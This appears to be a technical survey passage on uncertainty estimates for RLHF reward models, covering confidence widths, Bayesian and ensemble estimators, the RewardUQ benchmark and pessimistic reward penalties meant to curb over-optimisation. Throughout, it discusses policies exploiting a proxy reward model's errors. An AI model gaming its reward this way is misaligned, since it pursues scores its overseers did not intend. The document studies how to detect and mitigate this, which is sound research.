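The paper shows that maximum likelihood can fail without pessimism, using a problem with four responses to one prompt. The true head is (−1, 0.1, 0.9). All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, which differ only in the second entry. The other is between responses 2 and 3, and the person has a 27% chance of preferring response 2, although it is worse. If they do, the fitted head has the largest first weight that the assumptions allow, which is about 1.36 if the second weight is accurate. The table shows the consequences with 10,000 comparisons of responses 1 and 2, b = 3, v = 0 and a negligible λ.

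| Response | Embedding | True reward | Estimated reward | Lower bound with M_diff | Lower bound with M_single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 | 1.43 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.64 | 1.33 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A policy that maximises the estimated reward picks response 1, the second worst. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not change this, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 however many there are. With M_diff, the pessimistic method picks response 4, the best. With M_single, it would still pick response 1, because 20,001 of the 20,002 training responses have a 1 in the first entry, so that direction looks well covered. No value of b would make it pick response 4, because response 4 has both a lower estimated reward and a larger width than response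 1.

When a ranking has more than two responses, the pairs drawn from it are not independent. OpenAI split rankings into pairs, and in Zhu and colleagues' bound for this method, the matrix averages over the pairs from each ranking, so that each ranking counts as one observation. With nine responses per ranking, summing over all 36 pairs instead would require a b six times as large for the same guarantee. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in large samples, fitting the Plackett-Luce model to whole rankings estimates the head more precisely than splitting them into pairs.

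Zhu and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data and say the method may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They extend the confidence region to rewards that are nonlinear in the parameters by replacing the embedding with the gradient of the reward. The radius then contains an extra term for the reward's curvature, and this term does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows. For language models, they regard the KL penalty as a rough substitute for pessimism, since it keeps the policy close to responses the data cover.

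### Subtracting a reference response

The reference vector v removes directions that the responses share. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with two responses at (1, 1) and (1, 0), whose difference is (0, 1). The width of the response at (1, 1) grows without limit as λ approaches zero if there is no reference vector, but never exceeds b when v = (1, 0). Subtracting v lowers every policy's estimated reward by the same amount, φ̂'v, so it affects the comparison between policies only through the penalties. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common embedding in the data as v.

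One vector is enough for their method because it works with averages over all prompts. A method that calculates a width for each response needs a reference response to the same prompt, and the width becomes

b √( (e − e_ref)' M_diff⁻¹ (e − e_ref) ).

In the 100-pair example, if the new response is at (5, 0) and the reference response is at (5, 1), their first entries cancel and the width falls from 5 to 0.10. M_single gives 0.14 for the same difference, close to the limit of √2 times as much. If the reference response is at (3, 0) instead, the first entries differ by 2 and the width is 2. This width is appropriate because heads with first weights of 1 and −1 rank the two responses in opposite orders.

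Subtracting a reference response cancels a shared direction only if both responses have the same component along it. This is likely for features that the prompt determines, such as topic or language, but not for features that the policy can change, such as length. Suppose the two responses in every training pair were equally long, but length varied between pairs. The comparisons would then give no information about how length affects the reward. If the policy began to write much longer answers than the reference, M_diff would give a large width, but M_single could give a small one.

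In methods such as GRPO, the group mean can serve as the reference. An appendix to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calculates the standard deviation of an advantage by subtracting the group's mean embedding from each response's embedding before applying the inverse matrix. With M_diff from the 100-pair example, responses at (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, 2) each have a width of about 5 on their own, but widths of 0.10, 0 and 0.10 relative to their mean. Zhang and colleagues' training method also subtracts reference responses, but it does so to limit pessimism and keeps M_single.

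Some methods lose this benefit because they calculate each response's uncertainty separately before comparing the two. *RewardUQ* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty estimates for reward models, adds the two responses' separate widths to get the range for their reward difference. For responses at (5, 0) and (5, 1), that would give a margin of about 10 instead of 0.10.

### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian calculation gives almost the same matrix. As in the Bayesian version of LinUCB, the head's weights start with a normal distribution centred on zero (the prior), here with covariance I/λ, so each weight has a standard deviation of 1/√λ. With preference labels, however, the distribution after the comparisons (the posterior) is not normal.

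The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution. It first finds the most probable head φ̂, which minimises the summed loss plus (λ/2)φ'φ. It then approximates this penalised loss around φ̂ by a quadratic function. The gradient is zero at the minimum, which leaves only the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

H = λI + Σ σ'(φ̂'z) zz'.

The approximate posterior has mean φ̂ and covariance H⁻¹, so the standard deviation of one reward is √(e'H⁻¹e). This is the confidence width formula with H in place of M and without b. Reward models usually train on the average loss over n pairs, and in that case a penalty of (λ/2)φ'φ corresponds to nλ in H.

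The term φ̂'z is the margin, the difference between the two estimated rewards. The weight σ' is 0.25 for a margin of zero, 0.10 for two and 0.018 for four. Comparisons with uncertain outcomes therefore add much more information than those with predictable ones. In the 100-pair example, the most probable head is (0, 3.36), and each pair has a weight of only 0.03. A response at (0, 1) has an estimated reward of 3.36 with a standard deviation of 0.49, about five times the width of 0.10 that M_diff gives with b = 1. A response at (5, 0) has an estimated reward of 0 with a standard deviation of 5, which comes from the prior alone.

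Some researchers nevertheless leave out the weights. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) have people label the pairs whose differences have the largest widths. Each batch of labels changes the head, and with it every weight, so H would have to be recomputed from all the pairs. Without the weights, they only need to add zz' for the new pairs. They use H in their theoretical algorithm and the unweighted matrix in their practical one, and argue that the guarantee holds for both because the weights have a lower limit. If no margin exceeds four, every weight lies between 0.018 and 0.25, and the Bayesian standard deviation is between 2 and 7.5 times the unweighted width, apart from the effect of λ.

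Because this factor varies with direction, dropping the weights can also change which responses look most uncertain. Without the weights, a direction in which every comparison had a predictable outcome looks better covered than it is. There is little reason to accept this error when the reward model stays fixed during policy training, because the pass over the data that computes the embeddings also produces the margins, and computing the weights from them takes little extra computation.

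Das and colleagues' experiments suggest that even unweighted difference widths are useful for choosing which pairs to label. In a test with GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on the 5% of pairs that their method selected was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The test did not measure whether the widths match the size of the errors in individual rewards.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds the Laplace approximation to a reward model after training, without changing the model's architecture or training procedure. A Hessian for all of the model's parameters would be too large to store. It might also be indefinite, in which case the loss would curve downwards in some directions and the approximation would fail. The paper therefore calculates the exact Hessian for the last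 layer only. In its language-model experiment, with the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, this layer has about 512 parameters, so the Hessian has about 262,000 entries. This smaller Hessian, H, cannot be indefinite, because it is λI plus a sum of terms that are never negative.

Cercola and colleagues also use the uncertainty to choose comparisons. The policy generates several responses, and the method draws a reward for each from the posterior and selects the response with the highest draw. It then selects a second response based on its strength, on how uncertain the predicted outcome of the comparison is, or on a mixture of the two. Another reward model, PairRM, labelled the pairs in place of humans. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward models reached 57.7% to 59.7% accuracy on new pairs, depending on the mixture, while random selection reached 56.1%. With 3,500 comparisons, the best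 result was 63.5%, against 54.9% for random selection.

The larger experiment was run only once, and its best setting chose rivals only for their strength. Choosing them only for uncertainty gave 58.7%, so much of the gain may not come from choosing uncertain comparisons. Cercola and colleagues also trained the last two layers of the reward model, about 6 million parameters, but the posterior covers only the last 512 of these. They leave using these uncertainty estimates in policy training to future work.

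## Choosing and testing an estimator

The confidence width is one way to turn the last-layer embedding into an uncertainty estimate. Other researchers have used Gaussian processes, sets of small heads on one encoder, dropout before the last layer, heads that predict a variance, and heads with random weights. All of these need far less computation than an ensemble of complete reward models, but they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Some respond to gaps in the training data and so estimate epistemic uncertainty, while others respond mainly to noise in people's judgements, which matters much less for over-optimisation.

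### Other estimators that use the embedding

A Gaussian process predicts the reward of a new response from the training responses with similar embeddings. A function called the kernel, k, measures the similarity. An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper gives the variance of the prediction as

k(e, e) − k_e'(K + ν²I)⁻¹k_e,

where K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training embeddings, k_e holds those between the new embedding and each training embedding, and ν is the standard deviation of the noise. If the kernel is simply the inner product of two embeddings, the standard deviation works out as ν√(e'M⁻¹e) with λ = ν², which is the single-response width again.

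The more popular choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−D²/2l²), where D is the distance between two embeddings and l is a length scale. With one training response and negligible noise, the variance is 1 − exp(−D²/l²). It is zero at the training response, 0.63 one length scale away and 0.98 two length scales away, and it never exceeds 1. Unlike the confidence width, the variance is also large in gaps between training responses. For example, if 50 training responses lie at (1, 0) and 50 at (9, 0), and l, λ and b all equal 1, a new response at (5, 0) has a confidence width of only 0.08, because the data cover its direction well, but its RBF variance is almost 1.

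This flexibility requires a matrix, K, with a row and a column for every training response. For the 340,000 responses in the Anthropic HH dataset, K would have 116 billion entries and take up 462 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so Zhang and colleagues used a random sample of 2,000 training points. The variance measures epistemic uncertainty, but its formula shares M_single's flaw of treating every response as if someone had rated it.

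Small heads on a shared, frozen encoder form an ensemble that needs little compute. The version in *RewardUQ* has 20 heads, each a neural network with two layers of 128 units, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation of their 20 rewards. An extra term in the loss keeps each head close to its own random starting weights. Where the training data do not constrain the weights, the heads stay different and the standard deviation stays large, so this too is an epistemic estimate. For d = 4,096, the heads together take about 11 million multiplications per response, compared with 17 million for the confidence width. The heads can also represent rewards that are not linear in the embedding. However, a variance estimated from 20 members has a relative error of about 32%; the same formula gives 71% for five members.

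Dropout sets randomly chosen inputs of a layer to zero. Most networks use it only during training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on afterwards and takes the spread of the outputs over many random masks as the uncertainty. If dropout affects only the input to the last layer, the encoder needs to run only once per response. Researchers usually class this spread as epistemic, but a linear reward head gives reason for doubt. If each entry of the embedding drops out with probability p and the surviving entries grow by a factor of 1/(1 − p) to compensate, the variance of the reward is

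(p/(1 − p)) Σ φ_i² e_i².

The training data affect the dropout estimate only through φ. In the 100-pair example, where the most probable head was (0, 3.36), dropout with p = 0.1 gives a standard deviation of 0 for the response at (5, 0) and 1.12 for the one at (0, 1). The Laplace approximation gave 5 and 0.49. Dropout therefore makes the reward at (5, 0) look completely certain, although it is undetermined.

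Unlike this simple case, the dropout method in *RewardUQ* has no reward head. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is β·log(π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)), plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. *RewardUQ* applies dropout just before the layer that produces the token probabilities, and computes the mean and standard deviation of the reward over 20 masks.

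### Estimators that model noise

*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (PURM) gives the reward model two heads, which output a mean reward μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s for each response. To predict a comparison, PURM averages the sigmoid σ(z) over a normal distribution for z with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance s₁² + s₂². If the means differ by 2, raising the standard deviation of z from 0 to 2 lowers the loss on a wrongly ranked pair from 2.13 to 1.49, but raises the loss on a correctly ranked pair from 0.13 to 0.25. Training therefore increases s where the labels often contradict the predicted ranking and reduces it where they agree.

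This makes s a measure of noise in judgements. *RewardUQ* also classifies the uncertainty from a variance head as aleatoric, because such a model assumes that the reward itself varies at random. Under the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, each response has a fixed reward and only the person's choice is random, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. The loss also doesn't train s to be large for responses unlike the training data.

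PURM measures a response's uncertainty as the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of other responses, where identical distributions have an overlap of 1. Using s directly worked less well as a penalty in policy training. However, a response that the reward model mistakenly scores far above all others would have little overlap with them and so look certain. For example, if every s is 1, two responses whose means are four points apart have an overlap of only 0.14.

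The paper tests both kinds of uncertainty with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. As the researchers reversed more of the training labels, PURM's uncertainty rose until half were reversed and then fell, as a measure of label noise should. An ensemble of five reward models and a multi-head model called BRME did not show this pattern. To test epistemic uncertainty, the researchers compared ordinary chat data with five datasets of mathematics, legal questions, Chinese text and Japanese text. PURM's average uncertainty was higher on all five than on the chat data, while the other two methods gave similar values for all the data. But PURM's averages come from overlaps within each dataset, so they are also high whenever the model gives all of a dataset's responses similar scores. The model might do this with unfamiliar text, which would raise the average even if the uncertainty did not track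 errors in individual rewards.

The Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model, introduced in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026), tries to represent both kinds of uncertainty. It converts the embedding into 1,024 non-negative factors, most of them near zero. The reward is the inner product of these factors with a head φ, which is also non-negative. Both the factors and φ have probability distributions instead of fixed values. All responses share φ, so its spread represents epistemic uncertainty, while each response has its own factors, whose spread represents noise. Training draws samples of both and minimises the usual loss plus a penalty, weighted by a constant η, for distributions that differ from their priors.

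The method adds little training time. An 8-billion-parameter model took 11.86 hours to train instead of 11.70. Duan and colleagues set η to 10⁻⁵ because this gave the highest accuracy, but that doesn't guarantee that the spread is the right size. The distribution of φ also treats the weights as independent, which can hide directions that the training data don't cover, as can the diagonal matrix that Xu and colleagues used for NeuralUCB. With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. This is evidence that the rewards improved, but it provides little evidence about the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

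### A comparison of four estimators

*RewardUQ*, from researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four estimators under the same conditions. The 20 small heads and a Bayesian linear head both use a frozen encoder. The Bayesian head uses the Laplace approximation without its weights, so it amounts to the confidence width with M_diff. The other two estimators, the dropout method and an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head, change the encoder during training.

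The researchers started from two families of encoders. Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, are general-purpose language models. Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, are Qwen3 models that had already been trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Because the LoRA ensemble and dropout need more computation, the researchers tested them only up to 4 billion parameters. They trained each estimator separately on UltraFeedback (62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000). They then tested the estimators on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

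Each estimator supplies a reward r and an uncertainty u for every response, and the plausible range of the reward is r ± b·u. A prediction is correct if the preferred response has the higher reward, and confident if the two ranges don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

RS = CT/(T + αF) − CF/(F + αT), with α = 0.2.

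The score rises with confidence in correct predictions and falls with confidence in incorrect ones. With α = 0, only the shares of confident predictions would count, regardless of the model's accuracy. With α = 1, the score would be CT minus CF, divided by the total number of comparisons. The table applies the formula to two invented reward models and 100 comparisons.

| Reward model | Confident and correct | Unconfident and correct | Confident and incorrect | Unconfident and incorrect | Ranking score |
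|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, informative uncertainty | 60 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 0.60 |
| A, uncertainty always zero | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A, uncertainty very large | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| B, uncertainty always zero | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.62 |

For model A, informative uncertainty raises the score from 0.40 to 0.60. But model B, which has no uncertainty estimate, scores slightly higher because it ranks more pairs correctly. A higher ranking score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better uncertainty estimate. The score also depends on b, which affects how many predictions count as confident. The researchers set b to 2 for the small heads and dropout, and to 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

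Two further measures concern calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins by probability and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a model gives the response it scores higher a 90% chance of being preferred in 60 comparisons and is right in 48 (80%). In the other 40, it gives a 60% chance and is right in 24 (60%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

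The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) applies the same idea to the limits of the plausible range. The lower limit of a preference probability comes from the smallest plausible difference between the two rewards. A limit adds to the error only if the actual frequency falls outside it. If the lower limit in the first 60 comparisons is 85%, it is 5 points above the actual frequency. *RewardUQ* enters each comparison in both orders, so these 60 make up 30% of the entries, and the EBCE is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 if all the other limits hold. Lowering the limit to 75% would reduce the error to zero, but so would lowering it to 0%, because the EBCE penalises ranges only for being too narrow.

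The researchers considered only hyperparameters (such as the learning rate) that gave an ECE below 0.05 and an EBCE below 0.01 on held-out UltraFeedback data, then chose those with the highest ranking score. On RewardBench, the Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it scored below the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. *RewardUQ* does not recommend a single method.

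The choice of encoder made a large difference. On general-purpose Qwen3 encoders, the Bayesian head and the small heads, which keep the encoder frozen, did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which can adapt it to the task. On Skywork encoders, the two frozen-encoder methods were much more accurate and made many more confident correct predictions. This is encouraging for the confidence width, which in RLHF normally uses the encoder of a trained reward model. However, the Skywork encoders had also learned from 26 million extra comparisons, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of a suitable encoder from that of more data.

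Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew. Accuracy rose or levelled off, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration was mostly reasonable, with ECE typically below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. The main exception was the small heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 encoder, where EBCE rose sharply, possibly because of overfitting.

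*RewardUQ* did not train any policies, in order to keep the quality of the estimates separate from the complications of PPO or DPO. But RewardBench consists of existing responses, while over-optimisation involves responses that a policy has found by searching for high rewards. An estimator could do well on RewardBench and still do poorly on those responses.

### An early negative result

A reward model can be well calibrated even if its estimates of epistemic uncertainty are poor. For example, a model that gave each response in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found a less extreme case in which the predictions were well calibrated but the uncertainty estimates were poor.

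One study built ensembles from a single pretrained language model, giving each member a new random last layer and then training the whole network. Each member trained on a different random half of the data. Most experiments used a model with 417 million parameters and the TL;DR dataset, in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The study tested the ensemble by using it to choose which comparisons to label. At each step, the method picked the comparison it rated most informative from 16 random ones, up to a total of 4,096. Picking the comparisons on which the members disagreed most was no better than picking at random, and neither was drawing a random member and picking the comparison to which it gave the highest reward.

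Choosing the comparisons for which a single model's predicted preference probability was closest to 50% also failed to beat random selection. Gleave and Irving suspect that this method favours pairs on which people disagree. Labels for such pairs are noisy, and the model learns little from them. In the study's data, human disagreement varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the epistemic uncertainty.

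The failure to beat random selection could have had other causes, such as comparisons that were all about equally informative or a poor rule for turning uncertainty into a choice. Gleave and Irving therefore checked the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained an oracle model on all the human labels and drew new labels from its predicted probabilities, so the correct probability for every comparison was known exactly. They then trained the ensemble on a subset of the new labels and measured its error on each comparison as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's. Finally, they compared the ranking of comparisons by error with the ranking by ensemble disagreement.

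The rank correlation was at most 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. It rose modestly with more ensemble members and with larger models, from 117 million up to 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later confirmed that shared pretraining data limits the diversity of reward models.

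A correlation of 0.36 is not as bad as it looks, because even a perfect estimator's correlation would be well below 1. An uncertainty estimate gives the typical size of an error, but the actual error can be close to zero by chance. Suppose that errors follow normal distributions whose standard deviations are known exactly, and that about two-thirds of the standard deviations lie within a factor of 1.65 of their median. The correlation between the standard deviations and the sizes of the errors would then be only about 0.4 on a logarithmic scale. Gleave and Irving don't report how much the true uncertainty varied, so we can't easily tell how close their ensemble came to the best possible result. The ensemble's failure to improve the choice of comparisons is clearer evidence of a practical problem.

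A last-layer estimator's confidence width does not depend on differences between random training runs, because it covers every plausible head at once. But it leaves out uncertainty about the encoder, whereas the encoders in Gleave and Irving's ensemble were at least trained separately.

### Uncertainty during policy training

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the confidence width rises as a policy begins to exploit the reward model. They used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, and ran the experiment on Anthropic HH and TL;DR. They used half of each preference dataset for reward modelling and the other half for policy training. The gold model labelled the first half by sampling from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the researchers then mislabelled 30% of the pairs.

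Reversing 30% of the labels weakens the proxy considerably. A response that leads another by two points of gold reward would normally win 88% of comparisons. With the reversals it wins only 65%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.6 points. On held-out comparisons, the proxy's accuracy was 69% for Anthropic HH and 76% for TL;DR.

The researchers trained the policy with PPO for 1,500 steps with β = 0, so that nothing would limit over-optimisation. Every 10 steps they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty of the policy's responses. They compared the confidence width with two ensembles of three reward models each, one using 7-billion-parameter models and the other using 3-billion-parameter models so that its total size was roughly that of the single 7-billion-parameter proxy.

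On both datasets, the confidence width generally increased as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. The uncertainty from the ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less closely, and on TL;DR it did not rise steadily as the gap grew. Using five of these models instead of three did not help. Zhang and colleagues think the smaller models were too weak to learn the preferences well.

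Zhang and colleagues also tried the Gaussian process on the same embeddings. It behaved much like the confidence width on Anthropic HH, but on TL;DR its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, when the two rewards still agreed. They count this as a false alarm and prefer the width. That is a reasonable choice for a training signal, but high uncertainty can be justified even when the reward is right, since the policy may already have been writing unfamiliar responses that the proxy scored correctly by luck. The comparison is also uneven, because the Gaussian process used only 2,000 training points and many ordinary responses may have been far from all of them.

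The evidence is mostly plotted curves, without correlation coefficients. Even a high correlation would be hard to interpret, because the width and the gap between the rewards both tend to grow during training. Response length, distance from the SFT model or the step number could correlate with the gap just as well. A rise over time also doesn't show that the responses with the largest widths at a given step have the largest errors. Policy training needs this comparison between responses. If every response in a GRPO group has the same width, subtracting it from the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged, however accurately the width tracks over-optimisation from step to step.

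### How to test an estimator before using it

Gleave and Irving's oracle and Zhang and colleagues' gold model suggest a test that is much cheaper than a series of full training runs:

1. Train a large reward model to serve as the gold model. Use it to label the preference data, train the proxy on those labels, and fit the uncertainty estimator to the same data.
2. Sample 64 responses from the SFT model for each of about 1,000 prompts. Run one short policy training with β = 0 and save responses to the same prompts at several points.
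3. Pick a reference response for each prompt and calculate every other response's error as (r − r_ref) − (r* − r*_ref), where r* is the gold reward. The subtraction removes the arbitrary zero points. Rescale the proxy reward first, because noisy labels shrink its differences. An estimator based on M_diff should use the width of e − e_ref.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error separately for each saved point, and also among the responses to each prompt. Then check how often the most uncertain responses are overrated, since those errors do the most harm.
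5. Repeat the calculation with response length, the length of the embedding vector and the response's probability under the SFT model in place of the uncertainty. An estimator that does no better than these adds little.
6. Select the best of the 64 responses to each prompt by r − b·U, and again by r alone, and compare the gold rewards of the two selections. Choose b on half of the prompts and make the comparison on the other half.

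The best-of-n comparison in the last step matters most because it tests whether the estimate improves decisions, not just whether it correlates with errors. The control for this test is to repeat it with the uncertainties shuffled among the responses to each prompt. If the shuffled values work equally well, the estimator has contributed nothing. An estimator that tracks the error over training but not among responses to the same prompt may still help decide when to stop training, but it is a poor basis for penalising individual responses.

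A gold model can share its proxy's mistakes, especially if both come from the same family of language models, and this test would then miss them. Human labels provide a partial check. Among held-out comparisons for which the proxy predicts similar reward differences, it should agree with the human labels less often when the uncertainty of the difference is higher. The predicted differences must be similar because accuracy is lower on close comparisons whether or not the training data covered them.

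## Subtracting a penalty from each reward

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate is to replace each response's reward by

r(x, y) − γU(x, y)

and train the policy on the result, with γ setting the strength of the penalty. Responses A and B from the two-dimensional example both score 2, with widths of 0.2 and 1.0. With γ = 1, their rewards fall to 1.8 and 1.0. If the SFT model gives both the same probability and β is 0.5, the optimal policy now produces A about five times as often as B. Since U is itself proportional to b, γ and b have the same effect, and only their product needs tuning.

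*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses such a penalty for best-of-n sampling in a simplified model. The reward is linear, responses are random vectors from a normal distribution, and the true head lies within a subspace V. The learned head is correct within V but also has spurious weights outside it. The penalty grows with the length of the response's component outside V. For the response with the highest true reward among the n sampled, the expected gap between true and penalised reward then does not depend on n. As n grows, selecting by penalised reward eventually beats ordinary best-of-n sampling, provided that the highest true reward keeps rising. With real responses, the penalty can discourage real improvements outside V, which the model excludes by assuming that nothing outside V affects true quality.

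Coste and colleagues used PPO to train a policy against an ensemble of five reward models, with a quarter of the labels wrong. The variance between the models increased about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised their mean score, but only by about 20% when they subtracted a tenth of the variance from that score. In Zhai and colleagues' summarisation experiment, which also used an ensemble, the penalty raised the gold reward but lowered the proxy reward. They suggest that the policy explored fewer unfamiliar responses.

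### Deriving the penalty from a worst case

Coste and colleagues penalise the variance, while γU is proportional to a standard deviation, so the two penalties respond differently to changes in reward scale. If all scores and widths grow tenfold, a standard-deviation penalty also grows tenfold, but a variance penalty grows a hundredfold.

Hahami and colleagues derive the variance penalty from a worst-case argument. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a distribution p. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The policy trains on the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

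r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero, while keeping the total probability at one, gives

Q(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, with C = E_p[exp(−r/β)].

The adversary therefore moves probability towards low rewards. Taking the logarithm of Q/p and averaging over Q shows that the KL cost equals −E_Q[r] − β log C. Adding E_Q[r] cancels the first term, which leaves

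r̃ = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Q is the same bell curve moved down by σ²/β. That move costs the adversary σ²/(2β), so the total is

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

Coste and colleagues' three rules are special cases or approximations of the general formula. As β grows very large, the penalty prevents the adversary from changing anything, and r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can make any change without penalty, and r̃ approaches the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the minimum score. The variance penalty is exact for a normal distribution, with γ = 1/(2β). For other distributions it leaves out further terms, the first of which depends on how skewed the distribution is.

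The table compares the exact formula with the variance penalty for the earlier ensemble example, with scores of 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.43 | 2.43 |
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | −0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −14.60 |

For β = 0.5 and below, the variance penalty gives a reward lower than any member's score, which no reweighting of the five scores could produce. Hahami and colleagues point this out but still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because the further terms are hard to estimate from only a few members and because the exact formula is very sensitive to a single low score when β is small. Judging by the table, this advice seems sound only when β is large compared with the spread of the scores.

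Uncertainty does not by itself justify a penalty. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian reading of the KL-penalised objective leads to the reward β log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is μ + σ²/(2β) when p is a normal distribution. Uncertainty then raises the reward, and B would score 3 at β = 0.5. A policy that maximised the expected reward under p would use the mean. The case for a penalty therefore depends on suspecting that p itself is wrong, especially for responses the policy found by searching for high scores.

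### Calibration and the choice of coefficient

Treating the widths of A and B as standard deviations gives the following penalised rewards:

| β | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 1.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | −8 |

The smaller coefficient is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues trained policies with β = 0.05. Its effect on the optimal policy is extreme because the policy's formula divides the reward by β again before taking the exponential. The penalty divides B's weight by e^200 relative to a response with the same score and no uncertainty. It divides A's weight by e^8, or about 3,000, even though the training data cover A well.

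Because the penalty is so strong, the widths need to have the right size as well as the right order. If B's true standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, its reward would be −0.5 instead of −8. The size of the confidence width is unreliable because researchers tune b. Raising b² from 1 to 15, the range Zhang and colleagues searched, would increase B's penalty from 10 to 150.

Hahami and colleagues say their rule requires calibration. They note that ordinary reward-model training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label. They suggest keeping the annotators' degree of confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between a predicted probability and the label. This should improve the predicted preferences, but Gleave and Irving's ensemble had well-calibrated predictions and still gave poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

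A more direct remedy is to give the adversary its own coefficient. The policy's β limits how far the policy may move from the SFT model, while the adversary's coefficient reflects how wrong p might be. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity but say they "need not coincide" and suggest cβ for the adversary. With β = 0.05 and c = 10, A and B again score 1.96 and 1.0, and the policy keeps its weak KL penalty.

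Coste and colleagues had earlier used a variance weight of 0.1 with a KL coefficient of 0.01 in PPO, which in effect made the adversary's coefficient 500 times the policy's. Equal coefficients would have required a weight of 50. They found that most reasonable weights worked well, which suggests that the exact value matters little within a moderate range. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so it is unclear whether the weight of 1/(2β) would work at the small values of β common in RLHF.

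### Results with the confidence width

Zhang and colleagues tested LWUN-s, a per-response penalty based on the confidence width. They regard such penalties as too pessimistic and used LWUN-s as a baseline for their own method. The reward model had 7 billion parameters and learned from human preferences. They compared LWUN-s with ordinary PPO and with a policy whose penalty came from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models.

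GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, once in each order, because its verdict often depended on which response came first. When the two verdicts conflicted or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people voted. The evaluation used 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. If w and l are the shares of wins and losses among n prompts, the standard error of w − l is √((w + l − (w − l)²)/n). The table shows the published percentages along with standard errors calculated from this formula.

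| Dataset | Opponent of LWUN-s | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins minus losses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | PPO | 33.5 | 39.5 | 27.0 | +6.5 | 5.5 |
| TL;DR | PPO | 50 | 20 | 30 | +20 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic HH | 3B ensemble | 39.5 | 29.5 | 31.0 | +8.5 | 5.9 |
| TL;DR | 3B ensemble | 64 | 8 | 26 | +38 | 8.7 |

The lead over PPO on Anthropic HH is only about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could easily explain it. The same lead would reach two standard errors with about 570 prompts. On TL;DR, the lead over PPO is 2.3 standard errors, which is reasonable evidence of an improvement. The lead over the ensemble is 1.4 standard errors on Anthropic HH and 4.4 on TL;DR. The percentages in the last row add up to 98, but the missing two points could not change the result much. The standard errors reflect only the choice of prompts, and repeating the training with other random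 seeds would add variation.

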